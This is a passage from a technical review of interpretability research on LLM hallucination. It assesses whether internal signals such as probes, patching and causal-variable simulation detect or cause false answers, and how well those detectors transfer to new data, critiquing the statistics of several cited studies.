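Self-repair could help explain why removing the known–unknown direction from Llama had so little effect, but it gives no reason to doubt the large effect of masking retrieval heads. Redundancy among neurons could also hide the role of any small group of them. Ablating a component together with its likely backups would help check for this, but the backups are hard to find. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two. Removing random sets of heads, or every head of one type, revealed no large gap, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

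Freezing later components at their unedited values prevents them from compensating for an ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalization, or changing only selected paths through the network. Freezing every later component would be a mistake for features such as the entity latents. McGrath and colleagues explain that a component can directly affect the output only at its own token position. A latent at the end of a person's name can therefore influence the answer only through later attention heads, and freezing all of them would guarantee a null result. Researchers need to freeze the components they suspect of compensating, but not those that normally carry the feature's effect.

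The replacement value and measure also need checking. Che and Li, citing Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), note that conclusions can depend on the measure, the ablation rule and how researchers corrupt the input. Self-repair is another reason to use the continuous measures that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, since an ablation that lowers a logit by only 0.6 may not change any answers. Rushing and Nanda think partial repair seldom changes which components look important, because a few components matter far more than the rest, but they expect mistakes in borderline cases. Many features linked to hallucination are borderline, with effects of only a few percentage points.

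## Whether the signal comes before the error

Researchers can reject some causal claims without editing a model, because a cause must come before its effect. A transformer generates text from left to right, so the activations at one token can affect only the tokens that follow. If a detector reads the residual stream after the model has generated a false date, the signal it reads can't have caused that date. But a signal that comes before an error may still have no effect on it.

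### What each reading position can rule out

Of the four causal arrangements described earlier, the feature may cause the error, share a cause with it such as missing knowledge, register an answer already determined, or be a warning that no later component uses. For the question "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", a detector could read at four places:

| Position | Ruled out | Still possible |
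|---|---|---|
| The name, "Brown" | Registering the answer, because "born" is still to come | Cause, shared cause, unused warning |
| End of the prompt | Reacting to a written answer | All four, because a late layer may register an answer that earlier layers settled |
| The answer, "1987" | Causing "1987" | Shared cause, registered answer, unused warning |
| After the answer | Causing any part of the answer | Shared cause, registered answer, unused warning |

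The last two rows concern only the feature's value at that position. The same feature may also have been active at "Brown" and could have had an effect there. If the model splits the date into several tokens, the state at the first token can also influence the later ones.

Some readings that researchers describe as coming before the answer come after it. Kirin (2026) reports this problem in earlier versions of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, which cut each response just before a line marked "FINAL ANSWER". In 56% of 1,557 responses to logic questions, the model had already stated the correct conclusion above that line. *PARALLAX* (2026) flags a similar fault in a detector that compares states just before and after the answer token. The detector runs on finished text, and its "before" state already encodes the answer.

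### The gain from reading at the exact answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared reading positions in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which wrote answers of any length. They looked for the exact answer tokens, meaning those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on trivia, on Winobias (a test of which person a pronoun refers to) and on maths problems:

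| Position | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, Winobias | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, Winobias | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Reading the signal at the answer instead of at the end of the question raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.23. The last answer token also gave better results than the first answer token or the position just before it, where the model generates that first token. Part of the gain therefore comes from a signal that appears only after the answer is written, too late to have caused the answer.

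A model's reaction to an answer can by itself produce a signal that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) fed four models correct and incorrect one-token answers to the same queries, and in three of them the internal states for the two answers diverged. The models hadn't chosen these answers, so the divergence can't have caused the incorrect ones.

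Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe pick one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. They conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still give a wrong one. But the probe reads each answer after the model has written it, and a model may be able to identify a correct answer that it could not reliably produce. The experiment does show that the probe detects more than a question's difficulty, because it chooses among answers to the same question.

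A probe at the end of the prompt would give all 30 answers the same score. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) therefore defines the target of early detection as the model's overall risk of error on prompt $x$,

$$p^*(x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is incorrect}],$$

where $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$. If a model would answer wrongly in 14 of 20 samples, the best possible early score is 0.7 for every one of them.

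The exact answer is also hard to locate. According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), finding it requires the correct answer and often a second model, so the paper reads at the end of the first sentence instead. Using the correct answer to choose the position can leak the label. In Kirin's original maths test, the text stopped at the first appearance of the correct number, so the amount of text the probe read depended on whether the model was right.

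### Readings before and after the first word

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether a model's state is more informative before or after generation. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) found that probes on instruction-tuned models reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87 before the first token was generated. Probing one token later raised the AUROC by only 0.005 on average, compared with 0.030 in base models. The questions were mainly multiple-choice, which instruction-tuned models answer immediately. The late layers may therefore already encode the chosen option at the end of the prompt, and the probe may be detecting that choice.

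Roy and colleagues, whose steering corrected no wrong answers, looked for the signal in seven models at the end of the prompt and at the next four tokens. By the fourth token, AUROC had fallen from 0.663 to 0.580 in Pythia 1.4B and from 0.630 to 0.601 in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither drop remains significant after a standard correction for seven tests (the uncorrected $p$-values are 0.012 and 0.038), although the researchers say the first does. They also counted tokens from the start of the response, so the fourth could come before or after the answer.

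### Sampling one prompt until its answers diverge

A more direct test compares correct and false answers to the same prompt. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. An automatic search for key phrases labelled each completion correct, hallucinated or "other". A prompt counted as "bifurcated" if at least two of its completions were correct and at least two hallucinated.

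Of the 61 prompts, 27 bifurcated. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly, with Naypyidaw, 3 times and wrongly, with answers such as Yangon, 17 times. The bifurcating prompts included 12 of 14 with a false premise, 8 of 22 about invented entities and 4 of 14 about plain facts. (The paper's summary table gives 13 for false premises, but its full results show 12, which fits the total.)

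Akarlar then saved six correct and six hallucinated runs per prompt and compared the two groups' average next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was zero before the first token because every run had the same input. After one generated token, it exceeded 0.5 in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. In the other two, both arithmetic prompts, it did so one token later.

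Akarlar interprets this as an immediate commitment to a correct or hallucinated path. However, two correct runs that began with different words would also diverge after one token, and the paper doesn't compare correct runs with each other. The shared starting point is more informative because both kinds of run have identical activations up to the end of the prompt, so no feature there can explain why one run went wrong and another didn't. Such a feature can only affect the probability of a hallucination, and the random choice of tokens then determines whether one occurs.

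### Patching in both directions

To test whether the paths are reversible, Akarlar copied the residual stream at the first generated token from one run into another run of the same prompt, one layer at a time. Each layer had 24 trials, three on each of eight bifurcating prompts.

| Run and edit | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated run, state from a correct run, best layer (24) | Correct | 33.3% |
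| The same, average of 28 layers | Correct | 16.0% |
| Hallucinated run, correct state from another prompt | Correct | 12.5% |
| Hallucinated run, state from another hallucinated run | Correct | 12.5% |
| No edit, prompt sampled again | Correct | 10.4% |
| Correct run, state from a hallucinated run, best layer (20) | Hallucinated | 87.5% |
| The same, average of 28 layers | Hallucinated | 68.5% |

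On average, corrupting a correct run worked 4.3 times as often as repairing a hallucinated one. Patching layer 20 at four consecutive tokens instead of one raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3% and the corruption rate from 58.3% to 75.0%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an "attractor basin", a set of states that is easy to enter and hard to leave because later computation returns the model to it.

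The evidence for repair is weak. The best layer's repair rate differs from that of fresh samples at $p = 0.025$, but Akarlar tested 28 layers and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The comparison with states from other prompts gave $p = 0.056$. The rates are also unstable. The same single edit at layer 20 repaired 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of runs in three parts of the study, and corrupted 58.3% and 87.5% in two of them.

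### A mechanism, or correct runs that break easily

The corruption result has a more serious problem, because all the controls test repair. Akarlar compares the lowest corruption rate at any layer, 54.2%, with the 10.4% chance that a fresh sample is correct, but the relevant baseline is the chance that it is hallucinated. In the full results for the 27 bifurcating prompts, 55% of samples were hallucinated and 32% were correct. The low rate of correct samples on the eight prompts used for patching suggests that hallucination was even more common there.

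Suppose an edit carries no information about truth and only makes the model start its continuation over. If new continuations are correct 15% of the time, hallucinated 70% and "other" 15%, the edit will appear to repair 15% of hallucinated runs and corrupt 70% of correct ones. These figures are invented, but they are close to Akarlar's averages and don't depend on any special mechanism of hallucination.

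This may not be the whole explanation, since a correct run already contains a suitable first token and would probably stay correct more often than a fresh sample. So the edits probably do disturb correct runs, but we don't know whether only states from hallucinated runs have this effect. Akarlar could test this by patching correct runs with states from other correct runs and from unrelated prompts. If those edits also caused hallucination about 70% of the time, the asymmetry would show only that correct runs are easy to disrupt.

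That outcome is plausible, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A run that an edit had merely disrupted would also probably be scored as hallucinated, because only 2% of the original completions on prompts about invented entities counted as "other". The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence for an attractor, even in this one 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Early signals that share a cause with the error

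A signal that appears before an error can still be a mere correlate, because missing knowledge can cause both. The model's lack of facts about Wilson Brown dates from its training, before both the activations at his name and the false date. Reading activations earlier wouldn't rule out this shared cause, because it would still come first.

The subject or form of a question can also be a shared cause. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a model that is strong in science but weak in history. A probe could predict many of the model's errors by recognising history questions. A question with two options is also easier to guess correctly than an open one. Seo and colleagues propose estimating how well a detector could do from the question alone and subtracting that from its performance.

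Akarlar's early probe seems to have worked largely in this way. Its predictions from the end of the prompt correlated at 0.776 with the hallucination rates of the 61 prompts. Within categories, the correlation was −0.05 for invented entities, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for plain facts, and none of these was statistically significant. The probe evidently distinguished between kinds of prompt, but there is little evidence that it could rank prompts of the same kind.

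Missing knowledge can't explain every error, though. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a Claude model on questions that required choosing between two candidates. In one setting, 60.66% of its errors occurred even though it answered both relevant factual questions correctly when asked each one separately.

Yeom and colleagues make a similar claim about models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47% of their hallucinations, the instruction-tuned models put at least 20% of the probability for the first token on tokens that could begin the right answer. But in about 80% of these cases, the model began with such a token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model knew the answer. The clearer cases, in which the model began with a token that could not start the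 right answer, made up only 3 to 10% of all hallucinations.

Kirin tested a model of 2.6 billion parameters on synthetic logic problems, applying a probe to the first 48 tokens of reasoning in responses that had not yet stated an answer. Across questions, the probe predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token confidence. On a second set of questions, confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted errors about as well as the probe did. But the probe also separated correct from incorrect responses to the same question, a comparison that removes differences in knowledge and difficulty. It scored the correct response higher in 74% of 73 such pairs.

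This signal came before the final answer, but perhaps not before the mistake. A language model trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the probe, so the reasoning may already have contained a visible wrong step. Kirin's attempts to improve the model's answers by steering it along probe directions failed.

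## Whether causally tested signals predict errors better on new data

Someone who only wants to flag false answers may not care whether a signal causes them. But people will ask a model questions unlike those used to fit its detector, and there is an argument that causal features should hold up better when the questions change:

1. A correlate's relation to errors depends on the data in which researchers found it.
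2. A mechanism that the model uses stays the same when the data change.
3. A detector that reads the mechanism should therefore transfer better to new data.

The first premise is often true. If the unknown people in a dataset mostly have unusual surnames, a probe can learn to recognise unusual surnames and miss unknown people with common ones, such as Wilson Brown. But some correlates are stable. A falling barometer doesn't cause storms, but it predicts them even in towns where nobody has tested it, because low air pressure leads to both. If missing knowledge reliably produces both a certain signal and false answers, that signal could also predict errors on new questions.

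The second premise is less secure than it sounds. A model may handle familiar questions by one mechanism and unfamiliar ones by another, and intervening on the familiar ones would reveal only the first. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* defends causal methods but is careful on this point. It sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder". The first two rungs, association and intervention, roughly match Che and Li's association and control. The third rung covers counterfactual claims, such as the claim that a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with.

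Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. An intervention that changes how often a model refuses also doesn't show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Drawing that conclusion requires further assumptions about what the old and new prompts have in common. The paper cites work by Miller and colleagues (2024) in which ablating a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit was brittle when the data changed.

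What researchers can learn also depends on which properties vary separately in their data. In the paper's example, sentiment and topic always change together across a set of texts, so a method can't recover either one separately. Known and unknown names raise the same problem because they differ in more than familiarity. A direction could pass a causal test on such names without anyone knowing which difference it represents, and a detector built on it might fail on data where those differences no longer occur together.

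### Checking whether the model used its usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the argument on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They chose five tasks for which earlier work had at least a partial causal account of how models reach correct answers:

- finding the name that isn't repeated in a sentence, as in the earlier task with Ann and Tom
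- judging whether a price falls between two limits
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to withhold anything about Harry Potter

For the country task, the account is a chain of three variables: the city, its country and the written answer. To find where the model represents the country, Huang and colleagues trained a matrix $Q$, whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one, and swapped only the part of the residual stream that lies along those directions:

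$$h' = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{source}}.$$

This is the interchange described earlier, with several directions instead of one. Training uses only questions the model answered correctly, and adjusts $Q$ until the edited model names the country of the source city.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then checks a new answer in four steps:

1. Collect a "verified" set of prompts that the model answered correctly.
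2. Put the new question to the model, and save both its answer and the value of the country variable.
3. Copy that value into several verified prompts.
4. Score the new answer by how often, or with what probability, the edited prompts produce the same country.

Suppose the model answers "Peru" for an obscure city. If the copied value produces "Peru" in nine of ten verified prompts, the answer scores 0.9. If it produces "Peru" in three and other countries in the rest, the answer scores 0.3 and is suspect. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, but it requires an extra run of the model for each verified prompt.

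Value probing takes less compute. Huang and colleagues fit a linear classifier that predicts the country from the same variable, again using correct answers only. A new answer's score is the probability of the classifier's top choice, whichever country that is. A score of 95% means the variable looks as it does on correct answers, while a score of 30% means its value lies between those usual for different countries.

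They compared both methods with confidence scores, calculated from output token probabilities, and with ordinary linear probes. They trained each detector on the original prompts, then tested it on held-out original prompts (in distribution) and on altered ones (out of distribution). The alterations made the model less accurate without changing the task. Every test set had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

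The table gives AUROCs for the original prompts and seven of the ten alterations. Confidence and simulation each had several versions, and the table shows the best one in each row.

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, original | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.999 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
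| Prices, original | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Countries, original | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.924 |
| Countries, Japanese labels | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Countries, one-sided examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exams, original | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exams, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
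| Harry Potter, original | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten alterations and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On the original prompts, it had no such lead, and simple probes beat it in three of the five tasks.

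### What the comparison isolates

The two probe columns give the cleaner comparison because simulation differs from the probes in both its method and what it reads. The columns nearly match in the exam and Harry Potter tasks because the causal variable is at the end of the prompt. In the other three tasks, the probe at the causal variable averaged 0.92 on the original prompts, and the probe at the end of the prompt averaged 0.89. Across the six alterations of those tasks, they averaged 0.81 and 0.70. The gap grew from 0.03 to 0.11 when the prompts changed, as the argument predicts.

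Part of that gap may come from where in the prompt the features are read. The causal variable for a country is at the last token of the city's name, where the model has not yet read the rest of the prompt. Changing the end of the prompt would therefore disturb a probe at the end more than a probe at the name, even if neither feature affected the answer. Huang and colleagues also fitted probes to "background" features, which have no role in the causal account. These probes averaged 0.73 on the original prompts of the three tasks and 0.68 on the altered ones. They were worse detectors than the causal features throughout, but their scores fell less. A better control would be a feature at the same token that predicts errors as well as the causal feature but has no causal effect.

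A causal role isn't enough for good prediction either. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly on altered prompts, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its answer is wrong. Value probing also uses the causal variable, but its AUROC on countries was only 0.603 with the original prompts and 0.652 to 0.691 with altered ones, well below that of the ordinary probe at the end of the prompt.

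Of the five tasks, the country task is the closest to factual hallucination. In one series of tests on it, Huang and colleagues began each prompt with two example cities from a single country, then asked about a city somewhere else. With Vietnamese examples, the model was 89% accurate, and the best confidence score (0.933) predicted errors as well as simulation (0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score dropped to 0.739, but simulation stayed at 0.931.

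This probably depends on the kind of error. One-sided examples in a prompt may lead the model to write "Suriname" even when the country variable holds the right answer. Copying the variable into a clean prompt would then produce the right country, which differs from what the model wrote. Simulation should therefore be good at catching errors where something in the prompt overrides what the model knows, but poor at catching false beliefs learned in training. If the model has learned that a Bolivian city is in Peru, the variable will carry "Peru" into every prompt and the wrong answer will get a high score.

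The near-perfect scores on names also need a caveat, because the method there requires knowing whether the copied variable should select the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues infer this from either the sentence or the model's answer. Anyone who infers it from the sentence already has the correct answer and doesn't need a detector. Inferring it from the model's answer avoids that problem, but the method would then miss cases in which the variable itself points to the wrong name.

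### When the mechanism is unknown

Both new methods first need a causal account of the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a partial account is enough. For exam questions, they had no theory of how the model does algebra or law, only of how it selects one of several lettered options. That was enough to beat the alternatives when they added a distracting option, but on the original questions, simulation did slightly worse than confidence.

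Questions with a fixed relation and a short answer nearly meet the condition. For questions about athletes, a researcher could treat "birth year" as the middle variable, locate it using a few thousand correct answers, and then test the answer about Wilson Brown. But each new relation would need its own search. Huang and colleagues also excluded outputs such as "not a valid city", so their results cover errors among answers but not abstention.

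A biography or a summary is much harder because it makes many claims, which depend on one another and on the model's earlier wording, and no single variable determines whether the text is right. Of the five tasks, only the price task involved free-form text of any length, and its answer was still yes or no. Huang and colleagues suggest using automated methods to propose causal accounts, and building systems that write references to structured data, such as fields in a medical record, which would give the text a known structure. Neither suggestion tests the approach on ordinary open-ended generation. They also ran simulation only on models with up to 13 billion parameters, because a 70-billion-parameter model was too expensive.

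### Prediction without a causal role

*Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) challenged the idea that explanations of behaviour must rest on interventions. It reported that observation alone could predict how small transformers would treat unfamiliar strings of parentheses. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied the same task and gave a fuller account.

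In the later study, researchers trained 270 tiny models, with one to three layers, to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the first, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, and under the second, they must also be properly nested. The string "))((" is valid under the first rule but not the second. The researchers kept such strings out of training and used them to find out which rule each model had learned.

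They then looked for "hierarchical" heads, using only strings like those in the training data. The attention of a hierarchical head distinguishes positions where more parentheses have been closed than opened, which breaks the nesting rule, from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, but 32% of the models that followed it had no such head.

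On models held out from the analysis, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the models' training settings alone. When the held-out models had a combination of settings that the predictor had never seen, the AUROC for the settings fell to 0.54, near chance, while the AUROC for the heads was 0.73. The internal signal was therefore more robust to new combinations of settings, although nobody had selected it by intervention.

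Li and colleagues tested causation by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of hierarchical head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but models with another, more common type followed it more. They conclude that an attention pattern can predict that a model will follow a rule while making the model less likely to follow it.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their attention on the new strings. When they used attention on familiar strings instead, which is what makes the prediction useful, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A second experiment gives a simpler case of prediction without causation. In 79 models trained to turn English statements into questions, a certain type of head predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to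 new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating such heads changed the models' behaviour by less than a percentage point. Backup components could have hidden a causal effect, but the prediction didn't depend on finding one.

The parenthesis models are also evidence against the argument's second premise, because causal tests on familiar strings poorly predicted how the models behaved on new ones. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A quarter of the heads of the more common type reversed their preference on new strings.

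None of this directly contradicts Huang and colleagues, because the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which of many models will follow a rule, while a hallucination detector has to predict which of one model's answers are wrong. A head could reliably indicate how a model was trained and still behave the same way on the model's correct and incorrect answers.

### How well ordinary detectors transfer

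Most hallucination detectors have never had a causal test, and many transfer badly. Vaddi and Vaddi, whose scaling of H-Neurons barely changed the error rate, trained a detector on each of six domains and tested it on all six. The table gives the average AUROC over five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters:

| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
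| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The average was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Transfer was best between law and science, which Vaddi and Vaddi attribute to shared logical reasoning. Both domains were also tested with multiple-choice questions, so the shared format is at least as likely an explanation.

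Some detectors did much worse than chance on a new domain. In one model, a detector trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that neurons can predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another because the mechanisms conflict. A bias toward one answer could be a more ordinary explanation, since both tasks have two possible answers. If a model answers "yes" too often in one task, a detector can learn that "yes" tends to be wrong. In a task where the model answers "no" too often, the same detector will rank the answers backwards. The test sets were also small, some with as few as 26 answers.

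These results fit the argument, since the neurons neither controlled errors nor predicted them well in other domains. But the domains also differ in subject, format and what counts as an error, so the results can't show that the detectors failed because the neurons lacked a causal role.

Orgad and colleagues found a similar limit with their probes on the residual stream. The probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, but on tasks that need different skills they did no better than scores based on the model's output probabilities. They conclude that models encode several kinds of truthfulness, rather than the single, general kind that Marks and Tegmark's work suggested. Any test of transfer benefits from a comparison with output probabilities, because a probe can reach a respectable AUROC on new data just by tracking how confident the model is.

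Newer methods can also transfer poorly. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* trained detectors for Qwen3 models on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Its new method and a standard linear probe both did poorly, and the paper suggests that differences in answer format and type of error were the cause. Most of Vankadaru and colleagues' medical detectors also did poorly on a different dataset.

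*Grounding Probes* is the clearest counterexample. Its probes read a separate observer model, so the features they use play no causal role in the errors. Yet probes trained on one collection of human-labelled answers scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another benchmark, HaluEval. This result can be explained without a causal role, because the probes detect contextual errors, and answers conflict with their sources in much the same way in any dataset. Factual questions come with no source text to check the answer against, so a detector has to rely on less direct signs, which may vary more between datasets.

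Even there, the detector didn't transfer fully, because the cutoff above which it flags an answer was further off on the new data. AUROC doesn't measure this, but if scores were generally higher on the new data, a fixed cutoff would flag too many correct answers. Anyone using such a detector on new material would need some labelled examples to reset the cutoff.

### The comparison that is missing for hallucination

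None of these studies compares causal and non-causal features as predictors of a model's own hallucinations on new data. Such an experiment would need two sets of features from one model that predict false answers equally well on a first dataset and match in size, layer and token position. Editing the causal set within its natural range should change how often the model gives false answers, while editing the other should not. Researchers would then fit the same type of probe to each set and test both probes on questions about new subjects and in new formats, counting abstentions separately and using output confidence as a baseline. If the causal set lost clearly less accuracy, that would support the argument that causally tested signals predict hallucinations better on new data. If both sets lost about the same, a causal test would be a poor way to choose a detector, even if it was useful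 for choosing where to intervene.

Huang and colleagues' country task comes closest to testing this, but their detector identifies when a mechanism that produces correct answers is not at work, rather than reading a feature that causes errors. Few features of that kind are known. Che and Li's natural-value tests on entities mostly concern abstention, and strongly inhibiting the familiarity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku prevented a false answer on a single prompt. Until researchers find features that cause a model's false answers at natural strength, they will have few causal signals to compare with other predictors of error.
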